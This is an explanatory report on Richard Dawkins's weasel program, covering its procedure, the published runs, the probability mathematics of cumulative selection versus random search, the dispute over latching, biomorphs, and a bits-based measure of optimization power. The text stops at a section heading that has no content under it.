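# Dawkins's Weasel Program: Cumulative Selection and the Power of Search

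## What Dawkins's program does and what he meant it to show

The weasel program is a short computer simulation that the zoologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a popular book on evolution by natural selection. It starts with a string of 28 random characters. In each round, it makes copies of the string with occasional errors and keeps the copy closest to METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*, to copy in the next round. Dawkins's first run reached the line in 43 rounds. A computer typing 28 random characters at a time would almost certainly not produce it within the age of the universe. Teachers still use the program to explain selection, and critics of evolution still attack it, mostly because it contains the finished phrase from the start.

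### The mistake about odds

Dawkins was answering the argument that natural selection cannot have produced a complex organ, habit or molecule because the chance of all its parts coming together at random in one go is tiny. One of his examples is a passage by C. E. Raven on cuckoos, which Dawkins found in a book by Hugh Montefiore, the Bishop of Birmingham. The mother cuckoo lays in other birds' nests, and the chick throws out the host's own young. Raven held that each part of this arrangement is useless without the rest, so the whole must have appeared at once, against astronomical odds.

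Dawkins thought that measuring improbability was the right way to test such a claim, but that Raven had measured the wrong thing. Although mutation is random, selection is not, and the parts of a complex organ usually have some use before the rest evolve. An animal with half an eye, for example, may at least detect the direction a predator is coming from.

The same arithmetic gives even larger numbers for proteins. One of the four amino acid chains in haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, has 146 links. Living things commonly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁴⁶ possible chains of that length, roughly a 1 followed by 190 zeros. The chance of forming the haemoglobin chain in a single random shuffle is one in that number. Dawkins complained that people, often experts in some other field, kept citing such figures against Darwin's theory, which doesn't involve such a shuffle.

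He also borrowed an image from "an eminent astronomer", who compared the chance assembly of living things to jumbling the parts of an airliner and getting a working Boeing. Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CF002.1* (2004) traces the best-known version, a tornado in a junkyard assembling a 747, to Fred Hoyle's *The Intelligent Universe* (1983), and notes that Hoyle applied it to the origin of life. The weasel program cannot explain that origin, because cumulative selection needs something that already makes copies of itself. It applies to later evolution, including that of Raven's cuckoos.

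### Two kinds of selection

Dawkins wanted to distinguish single-step selection, which sorts things once, from cumulative selection, which sorts them repeatedly. Waves sort pebbles in a single step, leaving the larger ones in a different band of the beach from the smaller. With strings of letters, single-step selection means trying whole phrases at random and carrying nothing over from one try to the next, which is random search. In cumulative selection, the survivors of each round reproduce, and the next round selects among their offspring.

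Dawkins's phrase comes from the scene in which Polonius agrees with Hamlet that a cloud looks like a camel, then a weasel, then a whale. Clouds can undergo only single-step selection. A cloud may resemble a weasel by coincidence, but it does not give rise to a line of weasel-shaped clouds. A cloud can break up into smaller clouds, but Dawkins says cumulative selection could start only if these offspring resembled their parent more than they resembled any other cloud in the population, and if a cloud's chance of surviving and leaving copies depended on its shape.

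### The random baseline

To calculate the chance of producing the phrase by random search, Dawkins imagines a monkey at a keyboard with only 26 capital letters and a space bar. There are K = 27 characters to choose from and L = 28 places to fill. The chance that the monkey types M first is 1 in 27, the chance that it starts with ME is 1 in 729, and the chance that it starts with METHINKS is about 1 in 280 billion. The chance of typing the whole phrase is 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10⁴⁰.

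A computer that makes 10 million random strings a second would take about eight hours on average to produce the word METHINKS. The full phrase would take 1.2 × 10³³ seconds on average, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ years, which is nearly 3 million billion times the present age of the universe. Faster hardware does not help much, because each extra character multiplies the average time by 27. A machine a thousand times faster could find a phrase only about two characters longer in the same time.

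### The program step by step

Dawkins describes his procedure in ordinary prose. Elsberry, in *The “Weasel” Saga*, a series of posts on the program and its mathematics, breaks it into numbered steps, and a slightly fuller version goes like this:

1. Make a string of 28 characters at random. This is the first parent.
2. Make N copies of the parent. In copying, each letter has a chance μ of mutation, meaning that the program redraws it at random from the 27 characters.
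3. Score each copy by counting the letters that match the target, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, in the right place. The lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 28.
4. Make the copy with the highest score the next parent and discard the rest.
5. If the new parent scores 28, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a generation.

Some of this description is reconstruction. Dawkins writes only of "a certain chance of random error" and of choosing the copy that most resembles the target. He does not say that each letter has its own chance of mutation or that resemblance is measured by counting matching letters, though these are the natural readings. He does say that the computer chooses among the "progeny", so the parent does not compete with its copies. His description contains no rule that freezes a letter once it is correct, though some later retellings add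 one.

Elsberry also points out that the same program performs random search when μ is 1. Every letter of every copy is then drawn at random, independently of the parent. So the two procedures Dawkins compares can use the same alphabet, target and scoring rule, and differ only in whether a string inherits anything from the one before it.

### The published runs

Dawkins printed the first run at intervals of about ten generations. The counts of correct letters below are not in his book, but readers can check them against the target. *Analyzing Dawkins' Weasels* (2010), a blog post on the program's output, gives the same counts.

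| Generation | String chosen as the next parent | Correct letters (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | WDLDMNLT DTJBKWIRZREZLMQCO P | 3 |
| 1 | WDLTMNLT DTJBSWIRZREZLMQCO P | 4 |
| 10 | MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P | 11 |
| 20 | MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL | 20 |
| 30 | METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL | 24 |
| 40 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE I WEASEL | 27 |
| 43 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL | 28 |

(Where Dawkins introduces the run, the starting string has lost a letter in printing. The table uses the complete string from higher on the same page.)

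The first generation gains a single letter, the S of IS, and Dawkins remarks that it is no obvious improvement. The run is much faster in the middle, gaining nine letters between generations 10 and 20. It then slows again, and the last four letters take 13 generations.

A second run, from a different random string, took 64 generations. It had 25 letters right by generation 30 and needed another 34 generations for the remaining three. The strings printed for generations 40 and 50 both have 26 correct letters and are wrong in the same two places, but the wrong letters differ. A third run finished in 41 generations.

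Dawkins first wrote the program in BASIC, a slow language for beginners, and it ran for about half an hour while he was at lunch. Rewritten in Pascal, it took 11 seconds. He estimated that random search would take the same computer about 10³⁰ years. The exact running time did not matter for his purposes, because on any plausible estimate a person could wait for cumulative selection to finish but not for random search.

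Dawkins did not publish N, the number of copies per generation, or μ, the mutation rate. His timings are weak evidence that N was roughly 100. Getting through 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ strings in 10³⁰ years means about 400 strings a second. At that rate, an 11-second run would cover a little over 4,000 strings, or roughly 100 per generation over 43 generations. The evidence is weak because Dawkins rounded the 10³⁰ to a power of ten and does not say which version of the program he had in mind. There is no similar way to estimate μ.

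Anyone who rebuilds the program must therefore choose these two values. With N = 250 and μ = 1/27, Elsberry's version reached the target in 41 generations after scoring 10,250 strings, about 10³⁶ times fewer than random search would need on average. CoMSES Net's *Dawkins Weasel*, a classroom version updated in January 2026, lets the user set both values and turn selection off.

### What Dawkins thought was wrong with it

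Dawkins spends only a few pages of a long chapter on the weasel program, and he draws a narrow claim from it. Cumulative selection, he argues, is enormously more effective than single-step selection, so a calculation that assumes single-step selection can't show what cumulative selection can do. He adds that evolution would have got nowhere if it had depended on single-step selection. Dawkins argues separately, on biological grounds, that living things meet the conditions for cumulative selection.

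Directly after this he calls the model "misleading in important ways", and the one he explains is its target. In every generation the program judges strings by their resemblance to a distant, ideal phrase, whereas evolution has no long-term goal. The criterion in nature is always short-term, either whether an organism survives now or, more generally, how well it reproduces. If a lineage seems in hindsight to have been progressing toward a goal, Dawkins regards that as an incidental result of many generations of selection for immediate advantage.

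*Weasels, clouds and biomorphs, part II* (2009), a blog post on the chapter, ranks this as by far the program's most important defect. That seems right. The program would be recognisably the same with a different number of parents, phrase length or mutation rate, but without the phrase there would be nothing to score the copies against.

Dawkins also had a less discussed complaint, that letters and words are human inventions and that the weasel program applies mutation and selection to the same object, the string. In an animal, mutations alter genes, the genes influence how an embryo develops, and selection acts on the resulting body. He wanted a model that included this developmental stage.

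### Biomorphs

His replacement, which takes up most of the rest of the chapter, draws pictures called "biomorphs". Each biomorph has nine genes, and each gene is a whole number such as 4 or −7. The program draws a line, then two lines branching from its end, then two from the end of each of those, and so on. Gene 9 sets the number of rounds of branching, and the other eight set the directions and lengths of the lines. As Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) explain in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, these eight genes supply the coordinates of eight arrows, which the program lays end to end, multiplying their lengths by a number that gets smaller each round. With gene 9 at 4, the figure has up to 15 lines. Dawkins made the left and right sides mirror each other, partly in the hope of getting animal-like shapes.

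A child differs from its parent in one gene, by plus or minus 1, so every biomorph has 18 possible children. The program displays a litter of them, and a person picks one to be the next parent. The code contains no target phrase or picture. Dawkins expected a variety of trees. He started from a single dot and chose whichever children he liked, and after 29 generations he had something like an insect, which he reports astonished him.

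He had not saved the insect's genes, however, and found it very hard to breed the insect again, even with printed pictures of its ancestors to guide him, because there were so many alternatives. If each gene can take any value from −9 to 9, there are 19⁹ combinations, about 320 billion (Dawkins says roughly half a trillion). A program that jumped to a random combination each time would need that many jumps, on average, to land on any particular one. Yet two of the shapes he picked out, the insect and a "scorpion", are only 30 single-gene steps apart, and a walker who earned a small reward for each step in the right direction would cover the distance quickly. Dawkins immediately warns that describing the walk this way reintroduces a distant target, and asks the reader to think of the target instead as anything that would improve an animal's chances of survival.

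The biomorphs also depend on the drawing rule, which selection does not supply. In a 1991 appendix, Dawkins reports that he tried other rules and found most of them disappointing, with evolution running into dead ends however carefully he chose. The branching tree had been his first attempt, and he concluded that he had been lucky. Martin and colleagues later examined some 46 million combinations of genes and found that mutation produces simple shapes far more often than complicated ones. In their simulated populations, a fairly fit shape that appeared often could take over before a fitter but rarer one did.

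Dawkins called the biomorph program "strictly a model of artificial selection, not natural selection". The user acts like a breeder of dogs or roses, and a biomorph succeeds by appealing to the user's whim. In nature no one has to choose, because surviving bodies carry their genes with them, so the genes that last tend to be the ones that help bodies survive. *From genotypes to organisms (2020)*, a review of how genes map onto traits, draws a related contrast between biomorphs and Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs. Many Avida programs fail from the outset because they cannot reproduce, whereas every biomorph is viable until someone outside the system decides what counts as fit.

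Dawkins considered how to do without a person choosing the biomorphs. He planned to put the computer in his garden and let bees and butterflies choose among coloured biomorphs by bumping into the screen, though he worried that insects might see only scanning lines. The fuller solution would be a simulated world with predators, prey and parasites, in which a biomorph's shape affected whether it survived and the programmer had not decided in advance which shapes were vulnerable. He thought that someone could certainly write such a program, but probably not him, and he invited any professional programmer who wanted to try to contact him.

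## Why keeping the best copy works, and how long it takes

On its own, the copying step of the weasel program makes a good string worse. This is easiest to see with only one copy per generation, when there is nothing to choose from.

### One copy and no choice

Suppose that C of the parent's letters are correct. The program redraws each letter with probability μ, and a redrawn letter matches the target 1 time in K. A wrong letter therefore becomes correct with probability μ/K. A correct letter becomes wrong with probability μ(K − 1)/K, which is 26 times as large when K is 27. In *The “Weasel” Saga* Elsberry adds these chances up over the whole string. The expected change in the number of correct letters is

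μ(L − C)/K − μC(K − 1)/K,

which simplifies to μ(L/K − C).

For the weasel phrase, L/K is 28/27, or about 1.04, so a copy gains correct letters on average only if its parent has none or one. If the parent has two or more, the copy loses correct letters on average, and it loses more when the parent has more. With Elsberry's μ of 1/27, a parent with 27 correct letters produces copies with about 26 on average. A random string has about 1.04 correct letters on average, so a line of single copies, each made from the one before, ends up no better than random typing, whatever string it starts from.

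### Choosing among many copies

The best of many copies can be better than the parent even when the average copy is worse. Elsberry's post covers only a single copy, but his settings (N = 250, μ = 1/27) are enough to calculate the result for the best of many.

The last letter is the hardest to get right, because a successful copy has to keep the 27 correct letters and also fix the wrong one. Each correct letter stays correct with probability 1 − 26/729, or about 0.9643, so all 27 stay correct with probability 0.9643²⁷, or about 0.375. The wrong letter becomes correct with probability 1/729. Both happen in roughly 1 in 1,900 copies. With 250 copies per generation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 12%, so the average wait is about 8 generations.

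The program's score is very unlikely to fall during the wait, because it falls only if all 250 copies are worse than the parent. More than a third of copies keep all 27 correct letters, so the chance of all 250 being worse is around 1 in 10⁵¹.

The same calculation works for other scores:

| Correct letters in the parent | Average change in one copy | Copies that keep every correct letter | Chance that at least one of 250 copies beats the parent |
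|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.04 | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | −0.22 | 78% | over 99% |
| 14 | −0.48 | 60% | 94% |
| 21 | −0.74 | 47% | 67% |
| 24 | −0.85 | 42% | 44% |
| 27 | −0.96 | 38% | 12% |

Early on, almost every generation brings an improvement. Improvements become rarer later because there are fewer wrong letters to fix, and more of the copies that fix one also spoil a correct letter. The average waits for all 28 letters add up to about 45 generations, including about 18 for the last four letters. This total is slightly too high, because a copy sometimes gains two or three letters at once.

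Elsberry's 41-generation run fits this well. It started with no correct letters and had 20 after 18 generations. The other eight took 23 generations, including seven in a row with 25 correct.

### How much mutation, and how many copies

Elsberry based his mutation rate of 1/27 on the size of the alphabet, but it also happens to be almost exactly the best rate for finding the last letter. When one letter is still wrong, the chance that a copy completes the phrase is (μ/27)(1 − 26μ/27)²⁷, where μ is the mutation rate. This chance is highest when μ is 27/728, which is very nearly 1/27.

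At μ = 0 every copy is identical to its parent, so the score never changes. At μ = 1 the program is back to random search. The best of 250 random strings usually has four or five correct letters, but the next generation inherits none of them.

The program has trouble keeping correct letters well before μ reaches 1. At μ = 0.2, only about 0.3% of the copies of a parent with 27 correct letters keep them all. In nearly half of generations, none of the 250 copies does, and the score drops. Elsberry notes that biological mutation rates are also small but above zero. Dawkins called the rate in his biomorph program, one mutation in every child, very high by biological standards. Elsberry's weasel program has a similar rate, redrawing one letter per copy on average.

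The number of copies, N, matters too, because with too few the program can lose correct letters faster than it finds new ones. Computer scientists study the same scoring rule as a test problem called multi-valued OneMax. *Runtime Analysis of a Compact Genetic Algorithm on a Truly Multi-valued OneMax Function* (Krejca and Witt, 2026) defines one version of it as the number of positions that hold the best value. For the simpler case of a two-character alphabet and a mutation rate of 1/L, *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) gives a threshold for N equal to the logarithm of L to the base e/(e − 1).

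That base comes from the probability that a copy has no mutations, which is about 1/e, or 0.37, at this mutation rate. The chance that all N copies contain a mutation is then about (1 − 1/e)ᴺ, which equals 1/L at the threshold. For 28 letters, the threshold is between seven and eight copies. If N stays below the threshold, the search time grows faster than any fixed power of L.

The weasel program needs a few more copies than that, because a redrawn letter is right only 1 time in 27. With 27 letters correct and μ = 1/27, the score is as likely to rise as to fall when there are about 11 copies. A rise and a fall then each have about a 0.6% chance per generation. Elsberry's 250 copies are far more than the 11 needed to reach this balance.

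### If correct letters could not change

The arithmetic is much simpler with latching, a rule that freezes a letter once it is correct. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) analyse a guessing game with this rule. A player guesses all L letters of a hidden word at random, learns which are right, keeps those, and guesses the rest again.

A given letter is still wrong after r rounds with probability (1 − 1/K)ʳ. The letters are independent, so the chance that all L are right by then is

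(1 − (1 − 1/K)ʳ)ᴸ.

The mean number of rounds is the sum, over every r from 0 upwards, of the chance that the word is still unfinished after r rounds. Wilf and Ewens show that this is very close to

(log L + γ) / log(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2,

where the logarithms are natural and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For the weasel phrase it comes to about 104 rounds.

Since log(K/(K − 1)) is close to 1/K, the time grows roughly as K log L, whereas random search needs Kᴸ tries. The growth is logarithmic in L because the player works on all the wrong letters at once. With 27 characters, the expected number of wrong letters halves about every 18 rounds, so doubling the length of the phrase adds about 18 rounds.

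Wilf and Ewens were answering the claim that evolution has not had enough time. They imagine a population improving 20,000 genes, where each gene has a 1 in 40 chance per round of finding a better version. That chance assumes about 250 new mutations per gene per year, of which perhaps 1 in 10,000 is beneficial. If all the improvements had to appear in the same round, it would take 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds on average, a number with about 32,000 digits (the paper misprints the exponent). If the population keeps each improvement as it appears, it takes about 390 rounds.

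The estimate of 390 is too low for real populations, as Wilf and Ewens partly acknowledge, because many beneficial mutations disappear by chance before they spread. Their model also lets each gene improve regardless of the state of the others, but some adaptations may be possible only in a certain order.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, works out how much a fixed order of changes would slow the search. He illustrates this with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string is allowed along the way, four changes are enough. If every step has to be an English word, the player needs five, going through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. Arthur compares the valid words to offspring that can survive.

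In the worst case Arthur considers, there is only one workable path, and letters count only if they are found from left to right. If p = μ/K is the chance of fixing a given wrong letter in one round, the average time is L/p − (L − 1) rounds. For the weasel phrase, with every wrong letter redrawn each round, that is 729 rounds, seven times as many as when letters can be found in any order. This is still far fewer than 27²⁸, because the time grows in proportion to L. Arthur expects most real cases to fall between the fixed-order and free-order cases. Both reward each correct step, so neither covers a landscape with no reward for partial success.

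Arthur's calculations use a single string. He imagines a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels, one for each letter of the phrase, ignoring spaces, and someone who makes one spin a second. Spinning every wheel each time would take about 10²⁵ years on average. Leaving the correct wheels alone takes about 10 minutes, even in the fixed-order case. Adding locks helps the random method little, because N locks only divide the time by N.

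He then lets correct letters change occasionally, to find out how much loss the process can stand. Suppose each round redraws a wrong letter with probability μ and a correct one with a different probability, ν. In the long run any given letter is correct with probability μ/(μ + (K − 1)ν). Arthur puts his "error threshold" at the point where this equals 1 − 1/L, so that all the letters are right together a little over a third of the time. The threshold is

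ν = μ/((K − 1)(L − 1)),

or μ/702 for the weasel phrase. Above it, he says, the search becomes effectively random. That is too strong close to the threshold, since at twice this value of ν the phrase is still complete about 14% of the time, but it is right for much larger values.

The weasel program redraws correct and wrong letters at the same rate. A single string copied this way is therefore 702 times over the threshold, and each of its letters is correct with probability 1/27, as in random typing. Elsberry's formula gives the same result for a line of single copies. With 250 copies, the program can tolerate the errors because it discards the damaged copies.

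### The latching dispute

Dawkins's description has no latch, but William Dembski, one of his best-known critics, said for 15 years that it did. Dembski is a mathematician and an advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of a designer. In a 1999 essay on the website Metanexus, he described a program that works essentially like Wilf and Ewens's guessing game. It alters every letter at random, keeps any that now match the target, and goes on altering only the rest.

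Glenn Branch describes what happened next in *Weaseling It Right At Last*, published by the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. Elsberry wrote to Dembski in October 2000 to ask what the description was based on, and got no reply. Dembski kept using the description, including in a 2009 paper with the engineer Robert Marks, whom Elsberry had also warned.

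Dembski's main evidence was that no correct letter seems to disappear in the runs Dawkins printed. This is weak evidence because the book shows only the winning copy from about every tenth generation. Elsberry, in *Dembski, “Weasel”, and Video-Level Evidence*, points out that the winner's score can fall only if every copy in the generation scores lower than its parent, which is rare with many copies and a low mutation rate. He printed all 41 winners from his own run, and none of them loses a correct letter, although his code does nothing to protect correct letters.

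Ian Musgrave ran a similar test for *Dembski Weasels Out*, a 2009 post on the blog The Panda's Thumb. His program replaces one letter in every copy with a randomly chosen one and doesn't lock correct letters in place. With 100 copies per generation, the winning copies he printed from one stretch of a run kept all their correct letters. With 50, some winners lost correct letters, but the program still reached its target.

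A 1987 BBC *Horizon* film shows Dawkins's program running, and correct letters on the screen change back to wrong ones. Dembski accepted this in 2009 but wondered whether Dawkins had used a different program for the book. Elsberry says Dawkins told him in 2000 that the program did not latch, or lock correct letters in place, and that the original code no longer exists. Nobody can inspect the version used for the book, but there is no good reason to think it latched. In *Being as Communion* (2014), Dembski described the program correctly, without mentioning his earlier description.

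Arthur is sympathetic to Dawkins and thinks the model captures something important, but makes the same mistake as Dawkins's opponents by writing that the model fixes each correct letter when it appears.

Branch thinks that little of substance depends on whether the program has a latch, and he is right about its ability to reach the phrase. In *Dembski and Marks Are Still Mischaracterizing Dawkins’ “Weasel”*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Austringer, Elsberry compared versions with and without a latch over 100 runs at each of a range of mutation rates. The version without a latch needed two to three times as many strings at low rates, and just over ten times as many at high ones.

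The last-letter calculation explains the low-rate figure. With a latch, a copy succeeds if it fixes the one wrong letter, which happens in 1 in 729 copies. Without the latch, the other 27 letters must also stay correct, which happens in only 37.5% of copies, so success is about 2.7 times rarer.

Musgrave found a smaller difference, about 20%, in *Weasles on Parade* on The Panda's Thumb. But he had only four runs per setting, and his "locked" program kept an unaltered copy of the parent in each generation instead of freezing individual letters. This stops the score from falling but still lets most copies lose correct letters. Elsberry's comparison is the better test of Dembski's version.

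Elsberry also objected to Dembski and Marks's figure of 98 tries for the latched program, because his own latched runs had never needed fewer than 338 strings. The two figures probably apply to different set-ups, since the player in Wilf and Ewens's single-string game has roughly an even chance of finishing within 98 rounds, while Elsberry's program scores many copies in every generation.

A latch also makes a high mutation rate safe, because correct letters can't change. A latched search that redraws every wrong letter each round needs about 104 strings on average, compared with 10,250 in Elsberry's run and about 10⁴⁰ for random search.

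## Measuring the program's search power in bits

Search times ranging from about 100 strings to 10⁴⁰ are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed such a scale for anything that steers toward a particular kind of outcome, such as a chess program, an engineer or natural selection. He called the quantity optimization power and measured it in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities.

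### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would do as well.
4. Take minus log₂ of that chance.

If a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good. A random pick does that well one time in four, so the result counts as 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) gives this example, where the fraction is interpreted as the probability of doing this well by default. A one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits.

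Yudkowsky returned to the measure a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Neither post mentions the weasel program, so the figures below are this report's own calculations. The calculations rank strings by their number of correct letters and treat all 27²⁸ strings as equally likely by default, as they are when Dawkins's monkey types at random.

The chance that a random string matches all 28 characters of the target phrase is 1 in 27²⁸, so finding the full phrase corresponds to 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits of search power.

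For 24 correct letters, the count includes every string with at most four wrong. There are C(28, j) ways to choose which j letters are wrong, and 26ʲ ways to fill them in. Adding up the products of these for j from 0 to 4 gives about 9.4 billion strings. Since log₂ of 9.4 billion is about 33, a string with 24 correct letters is worth 133 − 33 = 100 bits. Getting the last four letters right adds the other 33 bits, a quarter of the total.

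Here is Dawkins's first published run in the same units:

| Generation | Correct letters | Bits | Bits gained per generation since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3.6 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 73.9 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 24 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 27 | 123.6 | 2.4 |
| 43 | 28 | 133.1 | 3.2 |

Progress slows much less when measured in bits than in letters, because later correct letters add more bits. The last one adds 9.5 bits, since 729 strings have at least 27 letters right and only one has all 28.

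A reader could easily understand the phrase with one letter wrong, though. Stuart Armstrong made the general point in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is.

The measure also does not depend on which characters the target contains, so any other 28-character target would measure 133 bits. Arthur calls this kind of difficulty "search complexity" and distinguishes it from structural complexity, which concerns the number and variety of a thing's parts.

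### Comparing methods at equal cost

Elsberry's run in *The “Weasel” Saga* reached the target phrase, a result worth 133 bits, after scoring 10,250 strings. The best of 10,250 random strings is typically a one-in-10,250 result, worth about 13 bits, and usually has six or seven correct letters.

Random search gains about one bit each time the number of tries doubles, because twice as many tries typically find something half as common. Going from 13 bits to 133 would take 120 more doublings.

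Arthur makes a similar calculation for a 26-letter alphabet. A billion random tries can find a target of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion tries each can find one of about 12. He uses this to argue against the "lucky Gaia" idea that, with so many planets, at least one would have a self-regulating environment by chance. He estimates that the Milky Way has roughly 10¹² stars, each with at least one planet. That many tries amount to about 40 bits, enough to find a little over eight letters of the weasel phrase. But this counts against luck only if self-regulating planets are much rarer than one in 10¹², and Arthur doesn't estimate how rare they are.

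### How fast selection can add bits

There is also a limit to how fast cumulative selection can work. Suppose the program starts with a random string and makes one copy per generation, with no selection. Mutation replaces letters with characters drawn uniformly from the 27 available, so every later string is still equally likely to be any of the 27²⁸ possible strings, and the chance that the string in a given generation is the target phrase is 1 in 27²⁸.

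Suppose the program kept every copy and copied each one N times in the next generation. After G generations there would be Nᴳ strings, each at the end of its own line of descent. The string that the real program keeps is one of these, whatever rule it uses to choose. So the chance that it is the phrase is at most Nᴳ/27²⁸.

Choosing one of N copies adds at most log₂ N bits per generation on average. With N = 250, that is just under 8 bits, so the program needs about 17 generations to find the phrase. Its chance of finding the phrase within 16 generations is at most about 2%.

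A single generation can gain more bits than the average. Getting the last letter right adds 9.5 bits at once, but with Elsberry's settings the program takes about eight generations to find it. His whole run took 41 generations and averaged 3.2 bits per generation, about 40% of the maximum. Some of the selection only makes up for copying errors.

Dawkins did not publish the number of copies his program made per generation, but we can also use the limit to infer a likely minimum. With eight copies, the limit would be 3 bits per generation, or 123 bits over the 41 generations of his shortest run, which is 10 fewer than the phrase requires. The chance of finishing that soon would be at most about 1 in 1,000, so he almost certainly used more than eight copies. This fits the rough estimate of 100 from his timings.

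All this assumes that mutation does not depend on the target. With latching it does, because letters that match the target stop mutating, so the limit no longer holds. Wilf and Ewens's guessing game uses only one string per round, which would make the limit log₂ 1, or zero bits. Yet the player finishes in about 104 rounds, because they know which letters are right.

Yudkowsky had applied the same method to animals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 offspring and the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 go on to reproduce. That is one in eight, or 3 bits of selection. He estimated roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals.

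Yudkowsky went on to argue that the human genome could hold at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful information. He later acknowledged, in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, that computer simulations had failed to support this argument. The derivation for the weasel program does not settle whether the limit holds, because it assumes that each string has one parent. With two parents, a child can combine improvements from separate lines.

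### The objection about cost

In the comments on *Optimization*, Tim Tyler objected that a measure of power that leaves out time, resources and the number of tries will usually rank exhaustive search highest. For example, a program that tried all 10⁴⁰ strings would be certain to find the weasel phrase, and its result would score 133 bits, the same as the weasel program's.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had a related complaint. A tiny target in a vast space can be easy to find if the landscape slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slope is absent or misleading. The weasel phrase is a tiny target with a smooth slope, because every correct letter raises the score. Legg concluded that a very simple program on modest hardware could get an enormous number of bits without being a powerful mind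 in any reasonable sense. With a phrase twice as long, for example, the same code would get 266 bits.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared two problems: finding the number that must be added to a given number to reach a given total, and finding the true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A random guess can have the same chance of solving either one, in which case both solutions are worth the same number of bits. But subtraction solves the first problem immediately, while no known method solves every case of the second efficiently.

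In reply to Legg, Yudkowsky separated three things: how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. He defined intelligence as "efficient optimization" and suggested measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. He later added that intelligence must work across many domains, which the weasel program doesn't do.

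Yudkowsky also argued that a program can exert a lot of power even if it was easy to write. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue should be compared with its opponent, Garry Kasparov, not with its programmers, who could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. By the same reasoning, the weasel program exerts 133 bits in every run, however little work it took to write. It also meets his condition that an optimization process should reach the same goal from different starting points, as Dawkins's three runs did.

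Yudkowsky answers the objection to his concept but concedes that a number of bits alone does not show that a method is good. Dividing the bits by the number of strings tried only partly solves this problem. Elsberry's run gained one bit for every 77 strings, compared with one for every 770 in a random search of the same length. But a single random string yields about 0.9 bits on average, a better ratio than either, so this measure favours stopping after one try. It is fairer to give both methods the same number of tries, or to compare how many each needs to reach the same result.

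Tyler and Armstrong came to much the same view in 2012. Armstrong argued that the measure already accounts for the resources a system uses, because it applies to the outcome the system achieves, and a system that runs out of time achieves nothing. Tyler largely accepted this, but pointed out that someone still has to specify the limits, since ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search would get different scores. Armstrong answered that the score should apply to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

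A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort. Power is a mind's effect on the world as seen by an outside observer who doesn't know how the mind searches. Effort is the amount of work the search takes, such as the number of rounds multiplied by the work in each, and it depends heavily on the method.

### Evolution as an inefficient optimizer

Yudkowsky regards natural selection as a real optimizer because it produces DNA far fitter than a random sequence. In *Optimization* he discusses the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He answers it much as Dawkins would, by pointing to cumulative selection.

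He nevertheless calls evolution "stupid by human standards", because it uses far more time and material than human engineers do. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with standard results from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(population)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading, which would take about 875 generations. In the weasel program, by contrast, the best copy in each generation becomes the sole parent of the next.

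Evolution also has trouble reaching some good designs at all, such as Yudkowsky's example of the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are efficient but very rare in living things because there are few useful intermediate steps toward one, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building any of it.

These comparisons are persuasive about speed, but they are not measurements. Yudkowsky gives no number of bits for an animal, and he accepts that we can calculate optimization power exactly only for small, formal problems. The search for the weasel phrase is small and formal enough for an exact calculation.

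### The program in writing on optimization and AI

Few writers on optimization or AI discuss the weasel program by name, and those who do mostly use it for teaching. *Methinks it is like a weasel*, a University of Leeds lecture, uses it to introduce genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions by mutation and selection. The lecture's exercise shortens the target to the word "weasel" and keeps the best two strings in each round. *War of the Weasels*, an article on genetic algorithms, stresses that Dawkins used a fixed target only to demonstrate cumulative selection, not to generate anything new.

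*The genome is software and evolution is a software developer* (2010) turns Dawkins's phrase into a family of test problems called "Shakespeare". A genetic algorithm does much better than chance on these problems, which the paper offers as support for the view that evolution developed the "software" in the genome. Whether genomes present problems of this kind, in which every correct letter counts, is a biological question. *Weasel Ware*, a page by critics of Dawkins, credits the Weasel program's speed to "active information" supplied by the programmer.

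None of these sources uses the program to draw conclusions about modern AI systems, though Arthur connects the two through a general definition of cumulative selection.

### Cumulative selection without a population

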